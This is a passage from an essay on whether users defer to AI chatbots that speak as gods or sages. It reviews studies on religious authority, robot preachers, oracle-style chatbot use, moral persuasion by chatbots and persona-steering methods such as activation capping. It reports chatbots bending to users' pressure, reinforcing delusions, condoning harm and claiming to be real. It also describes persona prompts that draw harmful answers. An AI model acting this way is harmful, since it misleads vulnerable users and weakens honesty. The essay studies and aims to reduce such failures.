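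The effect on non-believers is hard to explain as obedience to God, and nobody had told any of the students that God wanted them to make a loud noise. The verse may have made retaliation seem more acceptable, or simply added more violence to the story. Because the experiment had no version in which a king gave the same order, it can't separate the effect of God's approval from that of approval by any authority.

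In the terms used earlier, the verse was a portrayal, because it described what God had commanded other people to do long ago and gave the reader no advice. So a portrayal of a violent god may affect people even when they know it isn't addressed to them. But blasting a stranger with noise in a game is very different from attacking someone, and the study did not follow the students afterwards.

Direct replications of Bushman's study are hard to find, and the related experiments measure outcomes other than aggression. In *May God Guide Our Guns* (Pollack, Holbrook and colleagues, 2018), people who imagined supernatural help before a simulated paintball battle became more confident in their team, which might make them more willing to fight.

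Another 2018 study, *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*, tested whether religious reminders lead people to share more money. Subtle reminders had little or no reliable effect. This is a reason to be cautious about research on religious cues, although Bushman's verse was not subtle. The study also tested whether reminders work better on people who see God as punishing and authoritarian, but it had too little data to tell.

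Wright and Khoo (2019) review the research in *Empirical perspectives on religion and violence* and argue that the parts of religion linked to aggression are religious forms of general psychological processes, not something unique to religion. They also note that other parts of religion protect against aggression. If they are right, a revered secular leader who approved of violence might have much the same effect as a god who did.

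### The scientist and the guru

Believing an authority is different from obeying it. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) measured belief in 10,195 people from 24 countries. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* later compared language models with these human results.

An online generator produced the meaningless New-Age statements, and each participant rated the credibility of two of them on the same 7-point scale. One appeared beside a photograph of a man in robes in front of a purple galaxy, described as a spiritual authority. The other appeared with a man in an old-fashioned suit and a chalkboard of equations, described as an authority on particle physics. The researchers varied which man appeared with which statement.

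The scientist's statements scored 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average, and they scored higher in all 24 countries. Confidence in both men was close to the scale's midpoint of 4. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* reports averages of 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the guru in a sample of 301 of the participants.

Religious people made less of a distinction between the two. The gap shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity:

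gap = 0.70 − 0.21 × (standard deviations above average religiosity).

The gap between the scientist and the guru would therefore be about 0.91 points for someone one standard deviation below average in religiosity, and about 0.49 for someone one standard deviation above. It would reach zero only at 3.3 standard deviations above average. The scientist held more authority at every level of religiosity, although Hoogeveen and colleagues had expected very religious people to prefer the guru.

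Religious people tended to find both the guru and the scientist more credible than other people did, especially the guru. The credibility gap between the two men was smallest in Japan, China and India, perhaps because the guru looked more like a familiar religious figure there. Hoogeveen and colleagues call this explanation speculative because they recruited people differently across countries.

The experiment shows that a guru is less credible than a scientist, but it had no version with an unnamed speaker, so it can't show whether a guru is less credible than no named source. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another study in which people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to a famous name, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, than when it had no author. A sacred label can therefore make a statement more impressive, even if a scientific label would help it more.

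The guru also belonged to no particular religion, because the researchers wanted a figure they could use in every country, rather than a priest or an imam. But earlier research that they cite found that evangelical Christians were more willing to accept statements they disagreed with when these came from a leader of their own group than from a leader of another. People's responses to the guru may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to their own pastor, and a worse guide to how they would respond to their god.

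### When an expert can't explain

People may also expect less explanation from a religious authority than from a scientific one. *Varieties of Ignorance* (Davoodi and Lombrozo, 2022) studied this in three experiments with 2,524 US adults, many of them Christian.

In the first experiment, participants named things they believed without knowing how or why they happened. When asked for the best answer to "how and why?", they most often chose "it's unknown to me" for scientific beliefs and "it's a mystery" for religious ones. They also thought the religious questions were less worth investigating and more likely to be beyond human understanding.

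In the second experiment, an expert shared the participant's belief but couldn't explain it. In both science and religion, participants thought an expert who said "it's unknown" was more curious, knowledgeable and concerned with truth than one who said "it's a mystery". But they rated "mystery" as a greater threat than "unknown" only when the subject was science.

In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence on a 7-point scale before and after imagining the expert's answer. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, which later adapted the experiment for models, reports these average changes from its analysis of the human data.

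| Type of belief | Starting confidence | After "it's unknown" | After "it's a mystery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 5.39 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Scientific | 5.93 | −1.00 | −1.13 |

The word "mystery" did not clearly weaken beliefs any further here, even scientific ones. The effect depended on whether the subject was science or religion. People may simply expect scientists to know the answer and so be more disappointed when they don't. Davoodi and Lombrozo had asked participants how likely experts were to know, and accounting for their answers reduced the difference between science and religion but didn't remove it.

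So a religious speaker who gives no reasons loses some credibility, but less than a scientist would. Asking "How do you know?" could therefore be a weaker challenge to a religious speaker. But the experiment was about existing beliefs, such as whether God answers prayers. It doesn't show that people would accept a new and harmful instruction just because a religious figure called the reason a mystery.

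### Believers and the average person

Bushman found that God's approval made students more aggressive, while Hoogeveen and colleagues found that people judged statements less credible when they came from a guru than from a scientist. These results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Bushman compared a story that included God's command with one that didn't, using the god and scripture that most of the Utah students already believed in. Hoogeveen and colleagues compared an unknown guru with a physicist.

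An average can also hide a strong effect on a minority. In an invented example, signing a message with a god's name raises its credibility by 2 points for the one person in ten who accepts that god's authority, and lowers it by half a point for the other nine. The average change is (2 − 4.5) ÷ 10, or −0.25 points, even though the message has become much more credible to the people most likely to act on it.

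Those people are also the most likely to seek a sacred figure's advice. Milgram recruited his volunteers with advertisements and letters about a memory study, and Hoogeveen's participants came from student groups, personal networks and online panels, so none of them took part because they were looking for a guru.

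## Do users defer more to a machine that speaks as a god or a sage?

Nobody knows whether users defer more to a chatbot that speaks as a god than to an ordinary assistant, because no published experiment appears to have given people the same advice from both. People find robot and AI preachers less credible than human ones. But chatbots with no sacred persona have shifted people's moral leanings, and much of the shift remained two weeks later.

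The missing experiment would not be hard to build. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* randomly attributed advice to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The last two are both machines, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the role. A religious version could replace the AI nurse with an AI priest or god. However, the AI nurse was also described as trained on medical data, and the religious version would need to avoid a similar claim, such as "trained on scripture", because it would add expertise to the sacred role.

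Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which a robot introduced as an authority was less persuasive than one introduced as a peer. Participants answered memory questions and puzzles, heard the robot's suggestion and then answered again. The researchers had expected the authority to be more persuasive, as is typical between humans. This is only weak evidence about sacred personas, because people may dislike a bossy robot without feeling the same about a god they worship.

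### Robot preachers and prayer assistants

Mindar, a robot preacher at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and is the closest thing in these experiments to a machine speaking as a god. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated the human's credibility at 3.51 on average and Mindar's at 3.12. Each visitor also received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could give some of it to the temple. Of those who heard the human, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who heard Mindar.

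The human preacher's listeners were more likely to believe in God than Mindar's (62% versus 39%), and the sermons also differed. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief, but a second experiment, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, made a fairer comparison. A robot and a human gave the same sermon on randomly chosen days, to 239 visitors in all. Visitors rated the robot's credibility 1.15 points lower than the human's on the same scale, and those who heard the robot donated less and found the temple less credible. The experiment lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

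In a third experiment, 274 people in an online sample of Christians read one sermon, which the researchers attributed either to a preacher or to an AI program. On a 10-point scale, the supposed preacher scored 7.55 for credibility and the supposed AI author 4.40. Participants also imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel to their church and faith. These ratings differed much less, at 6.41 for the preacher and 5.41 for the AI, so readers can evidently respond to a sermon even when they distrust its author a good deal.

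Jackson and colleagues explain the distrust with the theory that people believe a preacher who gives something up for the faith, for instance by staying celibate, because a fraud would be less likely to do so. A robot has no appetites, so it can't make this kind of sacrifice. The Christians' answers fit the theory, since they thought the AI had much less of a mind, and that difference statistically explained its lower credibility. The theory may apply less well to a chatbot that claims to be God, because worshippers don't usually expect a god to prove its sincerity through sacrifice.

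All three experiments compared a machine with a human. To learn what its sacred role adds, researchers would have to compare Mindar with a plain machine giving the same sermon. Donating to a temple is also different from following bad advice.

People who tried prayer software for *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) had mixed feelings about it. Some valued it as private and impartial because it wasn't human. Many doubted it could stay impartial, and one worry was "misleading or cult-like influences". Even neutral guidance made participants uneasy, and one said prayer might turn into a conversation with a partner "that is not God".

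People may therefore find a machine less credible as a fellow believer but more credible as a judge with no stake in the matter. A god persona could benefit from seeming impartial and be hurt less by not being a fellow believer, but that is a guess.

Distrust does not keep believers from using AI. Relevant, a Christian magazine, reports that about four in ten practising Christians said AI had helped them with prayer or spiritual growth. Chris Breed, whose company sells video calls with an AI Jesus, said in a story carried by The Durango Herald, "You do feel a little accountable to the AI." His commercial interest makes the remark poor evidence, but it would be worth measuring whether users feel accountable to a chatbot.

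### Does religion make people more open to a machine's advice?

Believers might be more receptive to any AI, including one that claims no holiness. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people, in which those led to think about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations. The recommendations covered films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small and notice how fallible humans are, so they rely less on human advisers.

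The effect did not replicate. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of them, where 0 means no relationship. None of the five results differed significantly from zero.

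Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they cannot identify why the effect disappeared. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) pointed to two possible reasons: how well participants had followed the task and what they already thought of AI. Even if this explanation is right, the effect is too unreliable to support a prediction about chatbots that speak as gods.

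There is better evidence that religious people ask AI for moral advice more often. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The relationship held after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

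When Zheng and colleagues considered several explanations together, a general habit of asking for moral advice, from friends and other non-religious sources as well as from AI, accounted for most of the relationship. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on morality accounted for a smaller part. Religious participants scored higher on respect for authority, but it had no effect of its own in this analysis. Lack of other advisers doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the relationship was stronger among people with better access to them.

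These surveys were taken at a single point in time, so they can't establish causation, and they covered chatbots in general. Still, they suggest that people who use a god chatbot may consult many advisers. One bad answer is less dangerous to someone who also asks a sister and a pastor than to someone who asks only the bot.

### Moral influence without a sacred persona

Ordinary chatbots give moral advice that people rate highly. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice on dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times advice column, with the columnist's. The 187 participants, who included a panel of scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful. When they had to choose, 57% preferred GPT-4's. In a 2024 experiment called the modified Moral Turing Test, people who did not know who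 had written each answer rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of humans. These results show how good the advice seems to people, but not whether they defer to it.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots change people's moral leanings. The researchers built two versions of GPT-4o, neither of which claimed to be a god or a sage. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effect on everybody's well-being.

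The researchers measured people's leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm brings a large benefit, so the two views conflict. In the other ten the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both views reject it. The method, called process dissociation, produces a separate score for each leaning:

utilitarian score = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large,

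deontological score = share rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − utilitarian score).

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harms that bring a small benefit and six of the ten that bring a large one. Their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and their deontological score is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. The two scores can therefore rise or fall separately.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot, exchanging about 49 messages per person, and then answered again. They answered alone once more two weeks after that. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

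| Leaning | Straight after the chats | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological (higher in the group with the deontological chatbot) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian (higher in the group with the utilitarian chatbot) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large differences for at most a few hours of conversation, and the groups had started out alike. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the deontological gap shrank by about two-fifths. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases. If so, their general moral outlook changed less than the scores suggest. New dilemmas would have been a harder test.

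In the second experiment, researchers asked 274 Americans about 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory military service. People who had talked to the deontological chatbot became more deontological, which in turn made them less inclined to vote for each of the 11. The researchers had predicted this, because people who fear doing wrong tend to prefer leaving things as they are. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy. These results cover only the influence that came through the change in moral leaning. The policies were also hypothetical, so the study did not measure effects on real decisions.

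Both chatbots persuaded people with arguments, which is different from getting them to defer. A god persona might add authority to the same arguments, or it might replace the arguments with "because I command it" and lose most of its influence. Lyu and colleagues' design could distinguish these possibilities if one group received the arguments from a plain assistant, another received the same arguments from a god persona, and a third received only the god persona's verdicts.

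### Asking a chatbot as one would ask an oracle

People can treat a model as an oracle even when no one has given it that role. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) defines this as asking a model for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question, rather than for help in reaching one's own. The questions below are invented, but the categories and shares come from the study, which used a model to label messages from two public chat collections.

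| What the user wants | Asking an oracle | Asking for help | Share asked as of an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | "Is my father angry with me?" | "What might explain my father's silence?" | Over 90% |
| To judge right and wrong | "Is it wrong to refuse him?" | "How do people see this duty?" | Over 90% |
| To choose an action | "Should I move in with him?" | "What are the options for his care?" | 44% to 45% |
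| To write to someone | "Write him a letter saying no." | "Make my letter to him kinder." | 52% to 56% |

Personal questions of these kinds made up 18% of about 60,000 messages to ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, which the researchers had screened for a personal element. They made up 38% of a collection of 8,526 messages from 2026.

Most people would also ask a friend "Is it wrong to refuse him?" in those words, so the label "oracle" can overstate how much authority the user is granting. The study did not measure whether anyone followed the answers.

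Cheng and colleagues also persuaded 52 regular users to share labels and statistics from their chat histories, covering more than 140,000 messages. Among the personal questions each user asked, the odds of an oracle-style request rose by about 40% a year. Such requests stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the model to write personal messages for them less often. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they used AI most. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they wanted to rely on it less in this way, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

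An experiment with 520 people tested whether it matters if users think they are talking to an AI or a person. Participants discussed a decision they were facing with a partner labeled as one or the other. The partner was always a recent model, such as GPT 5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, instructed in one condition to play a human. Oracle-style requests made up 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The instructions for playing a human also changed how the model replied, so the gap can't be attributed to the label alone. However, the gap was already present in participants' second messages (16.9% against 7.9%), when they had seen only one reply.

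People asked for more verdicts when they thought they were talking to a machine. Among participants who thought this, those whose metaphor for AI was one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of asking for at least one verdict. A machine that speaks as a god and says "my child" might seem both superhuman and warm, which could encourage such requests, but the study didn't test any religious characters.

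### An oracle that bends to the person asking

Cheng and colleagues argue that tarot cards and coin tosses are valuable partly because their results don't depend on what the person consulting them hopes to hear. Someone who is disappointed when a coin lands on heads learns something about what they wanted, and the ambiguous words of an ancient oracle likewise left the asker to work out their meaning. A language model gives a specific, often confident answer and tends to agree with the user, so it can repeat a person's existing preference as if it were independent advice.

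*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) gave five frontier models moral dilemmas from respected religious texts, for which the tradition's own answer was known. When the models did not know the user's faith, they gave secular, therapeutic advice. One line identifying the user as a practising believer was enough to produce a faithful first answer, but the models did not reliably hold to it when the user pressed for a different one. A longer guide based on the tradition's sources improved both the first answers and how well the models held to them.

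The benchmark tested advice to believers without a god persona, but the same weakness would be worse in a chatbot that speaks as a god. A man who wants to lock his brother in a room could press a reluctant Krishna chatbot until it agreed, then feel that a god had told him to do it. An experiment that measures only whether users move towards the chatbot's opinion would miss this, because his opinion would not have changed. It would also need to measure how certain he became and whether he would have acted without the chatbot's approval.

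Chatbots that challenge people can encourage them to ask for verdicts, as flattering ones do. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, challenged them or did neither. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the one that did neither. A chatbot that speaks as a stern prophet could therefore draw such requests as readily as one that speaks as an indulgent guru, though the increase over the third chatbot was only about one message in a hundred.

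### When the user makes the chatbot divine

Users of a god app can usually tell from its name and pictures that they are talking to an assigned persona. Other people open an ordinary chatbot and gradually come to believe that a god is answering, or that the chatbot has recognised them as a prophet. Rules about god apps would not cover those conversations, and we can learn little from those conversations about how an ordinary user responds to a labelled Jesus bot.

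In June 2026, a researcher who studies AI and religion wrote in Open Forum about finding numerous cases in which chatbots had condoned or encouraged harm after long, absorbing conversations. People often call this "AI psychosis", though it isn't a formal diagnosis. The researcher notes that there are no official statistics. Case reports also can't establish whether the chatbot started a delusion, strengthened one or merely gave it an outlet.

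The tests in *Lost in Delusion*, and the conversation in which Qwen called an insistent user a pioneer, suggest that a model can strengthen a delusion. But both involved simulated users, so they can't show how far a real person would believe such replies or act on them.

A believer who hears a troubling message in church can usually ask somebody else about it. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) points out that clergy, religious texts and long-established communities have traditionally mediated trust in forces beyond human understanding. A private chat with a chatbot can leave out all three. Their absence may affect deference more than whether the chatbot calls itself a god, since volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments were far more likely to stop when other people beside them refused to go on.

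Researchers could not ethically try to induce such beliefs in an experiment. They could ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, as Cheng and colleagues did, and look at the order of events. If users address the chatbot with reverence before they start letting it make their decisions, the sacred role may be contributing to their deference. If the reverence comes later, it may describe a dependence that had already formed.

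## Can a model speak as a god and keep its own limits?

A model can sometimes keep its limits while it plays another character. The best evidence comes from two open models, where keeping the activations close to those of the default assistant cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60%. Nobody seems to have repeated this with a sacred persona. Most god chatbots depend instead on the AI company's written rules and whatever safeguards the app's builder adds, and there is little public evidence of how well either works.

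Take the man who asks whether to lock up his brother for leaving the faith. In this invented reply, a Krishna chatbot stays in character without approving:

"Arjuna was born to fight the battle he asked me about. You ask me about a locked door with your brother behind it, and I do not call that your duty. Sit with him tonight, and listen before you speak."

Any recent model could write this once, but it is hard to get a model to do it every time, including when the user argues back.

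### What the companies' rules allow

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may take on a voice that an app builder or user asks for, as a good actor would, but its own values should stay the same. Whatever the app builder writes, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A god persona built on Claude could therefore say "my child", but it should not insist, as Father Justin did, that it is real.

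OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Under this scheme, a developer who writes "You are God" can choose the model's voice but cannot change OpenAI's boundaries.

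Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, models were to obey developers and users except in certain categories of request. One example of a harmful instruction was a request for advice that helps a user carry out a violent act (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the later edition similar in philosophy and in practice, so the limit on harmful instructions probably still applies.

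The violence example applies more clearly to harmful compliance than to endorsement, and "Yes, my child. Bar the door" contains no practical help. The newer value of human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, seems more relevant, since a god whose word is final leaves the user little to decide. But a developer could reply that the user chose to consult a god. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult ones.

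Written rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, so someone has to check whether they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's tests for this. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution and promises to report departures from it in its models' system cards. Neither company appears to have published results for a god persona.

The rules also cover only some models. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A builder can use another company's model, and users may have no way of knowing. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) found that QuranGPT disclosed its model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while SheikhGPT, which plays a virtual scholar, disclosed very little.

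### Activation capping

Activation capping works on the model's internal numbers rather than its instructions. When the activations fall below a threshold on the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues move them back up to it. Despite the name, the method sets a minimum:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ (tau) is the threshold. When the position along the axis, h·v, is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change.

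The invented two-number activations from earlier show the effect. The axis there was (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose τ is 8.

| Character | Activation before | Position before | Activation after | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (6, 6) | 8.4 | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| Angel | (0, 5) | 3 | (4, 8) | 8 |
| Demon | (3, 1) | 3 | (7, 4) | 8 |

For the angel, the minimum is 3 − 8 = −5. Subtracting −5 × (0.8, 0.6) adds (4, 3) to the activation, which brings it to the threshold. The same vector is added to the demon's activation. The two still differ by as much as before, because the method changes only the position along the axis. So capping may restore some of the assistant's habits without erasing the character, but it may also leave some of the demon's cruelty in place.

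Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play characters likely to help with something harmful, such as an extremist who promotes violence. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not fall on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

A 60% fall still leaves many harmful answers when the starting rate is high. Uncapped models gave harmful answers to 65–89% of prompts like these. A model that started at 80% would end at 32%, whereas the same questions without a persona produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues also reported the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds they tried, so the fall could be smaller on new prompts.

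### Would capping flatten a harmless sage?

Nobody has tested whether a model with capping can still play a harmless sage, and there are reasons to expect either outcome. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model with capping might therefore stay in character as a sage too.

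However, the axis seems to reflect a character's voice as well as safety. In Qwen, the traits furthest from the assistant include enigmatic and dramatic, while grounded and transparent are near the assistant's end. Capping would probably change a sage who talks in riddles more than one who explains himself plainly. It also doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones, so it would move the angel about as much as the demon.

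The number of characters affected depends on the threshold, which Lu and colleagues describe in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They set it at the 25th percentile of positions in a large collection of answers, most of them from assigned roles, which should leave about three-quarters of such answers unchanged. They also say it is roughly the default assistant's average position. Since the assistant is near one end of the axis, a threshold there would affect most characters, and probably nearly every sage.

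Some of what capping removes may be worth losing. In another conversation, Qwen wrote "I will be with you forever" to a simulated user who was withdrawing from other people. With capping, its reply was still comforting but encouraged contact with others. Yet a Christian might miss that kind of promise, because Jesus's last words in Matthew's gospel include "I am with you always". Ideally, a capped Jesus chatbot could quote the verse without presenting itself as the user's only companion.

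A fair test would have capped and uncapped models play the same harmless sage, and ask readers which replies sound like him. The test should also include requests for approval, because the 60% figure comes mainly from requests for harmful information. Even if capping passed, few god apps could use it soon, because whoever runs the model has to apply it, and a builder who rents access to GPT or Claude can't. Lu and colleagues describe its use in real products as an open challenge.

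### Three attention heads that change a model's style

An ideal method would change a model's voice without changing its judgement. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce a persona. They compared the model's activations under prompts that encouraged a trait and prompts that discouraged it. They then scored each attention head, a component that carries information between words, by how much it contributed to the difference.

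Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and three in Llama-3.1-8B, that could be steered to change the model's persona. Steering only those heads garbled the text less than the usual method does. The researchers named them Style Modulation Heads because they had little effect on factual content or on how well the model followed instructions.

The experiment found less separation than the name suggests. The same few heads contributed heavily to all six personas tested (evil, sycophantic, prone to making up facts, humorous, passionate and chronically helpless), so the parts that make a model funny also help to make it malicious. A developer might still be able to add solemnity without dogmatism, because the same heads could carry different traits as different patterns of numbers. Researchers could test this by extracting a "solemn" direction from these heads,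 steering the model with it, and counting how many harmful acts the model endorses.

Izawa and colleagues' results also suggest that capability tests could miss any damage capping does to a model's writing. When they steered Qwen and Llama too strongly in the usual way, the text became incoherent, but scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas. Capping is gentler, since it does nothing above the threshold, but a capped model could still write poor scripture while passing a maths test.

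### Disclaimers and safeguards in religious apps

Developers of religious chatbots can also limit what the persona claims to be. Ahmad contrasts Islamic chatbots that present their answers as education, such as ChatILM, with those whose answers resemble a fatwa (a ruling on Islamic law from a qualified scholar), such as SheikhGPT. Ahmad recommends that every app make this distinction clear, cite its sources and include more than one school of law. Ansari Chat already shows several scholarly views.

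Dubai's official "Virtual Ifta" service answered only a fixed set of common questions, so it was unlikely to improvise an approval of violence, but it also couldn't help much with unusual problems. Saudi Arabia's official "fatwa robots" in the Grand Mosque can connect pilgrims to a human scholar by video. A model speaking as a god could similarly refer the man with the locked door to a priest for a second opinion.

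Ahmad's survey describes these designs but does not measure whether they change what users believe or do. A disclaimer shows users how much authority an answer has and can help them recognise a portrayal. It does not improve the answer, so "Lock him in" is still bad advice when it follows "This is not a fatwa".

A notice that the god is only software may also matter less to some believers than developers expect. In Tabla's *Many Are Turning to Faith-based Chatbots for Spiritual Guidance*, the anthropologist Holly Walters asks, "If a stone idol can house God, why not a server?" Hindu worshippers know that a statue is made of stone, and many still see the divine in it. Learning that a Krishna chatbot runs on a language model might not convince them that Krishna isn't speaking through it.

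Vikas Sahu added safeguards to his GitaGPT after it made early remarks about killing, and Tabla quotes him as realising that the project "wasn't just code – it was conscience". He does not seem to have published what the safeguards are or how the bot's answers changed. Ali's prompts from 2023 would make a reasonable before-and-after test if anyone had saved the old replies. Walters worries instead that people stop asking who is speaking and accept the algorithm as divine. Blocking violent answers would not prevent that, and might make it worse if the remaining answers seem wiser.

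### Does a filtered god misrepresent the tradition?

A believer could object that a Krishna who never tells anyone to fight is not the Krishna of the Gita. A filter against violence could remove his command that Arjuna fight, and a filter against insults could remove the passage early in the second chapter where he scolds Arjuna for being unmanly. Either filter would also let a software company decide what Krishna may say.

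Ahmad worries that a single confident answer from an Islamic chatbot hides other readings, as Das and colleagues did about Gita bots. Muslim jurists expect to disagree, and they often add caveats about weak evidence or minority views. A safety filter could also hide disagreement by removing opinions its developer dislikes.

A chatbot can report everything in the scripture without applying all of it to the user. It can quote Krishna's command, explain that he gave it to Arjuna, a warrior on a battlefield, describe how different schools read it, and still decline to tell a man to lock up his brother. An unfiltered bot is unfaithful to the scripture if it turns advice to Arjuna into permission for anyone. Ahmad notes that in Islamic ethics a person who issues a ruling is accountable to the community and to God. A program can't take on that responsibility, so a bot that declines to rule may be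 closer to the tradition than one that rules freely.

For some believers, an app misrepresents God by speaking as him at all, whatever its filters. Daniyal Mahmood Ahmad, in *When machines speak as gods*, a critique in the Muslim publication Al Hakam, points out that direct dialogue with God was historically an honour for prophets and saints. Making the app's answers kinder or more accurate would not meet that objection. Writing "the Gita teaches" instead of "I teach" might, though the app would then no longer have a god persona. Some users might not mind losing it. Vijay Meel, a student who consults GitaGPT every week, told an interviewer, "I don't need God to be real. I just need to feel heard."

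The distinction between reporting and applying works well for killing, where most believers would also want the bot to refuse. It works less well for divorce, because sincere believers disagree about whether divorce is wrong, and a company that filtered out every strict answer would be taking a side. For divorce, Ahmad's advice to show the range of opinion seems better than removing the strict views. A god who lists several schools of thought no longer sounds like the final authority, but that is probably acceptable when the user is deciding whether to leave her husband.
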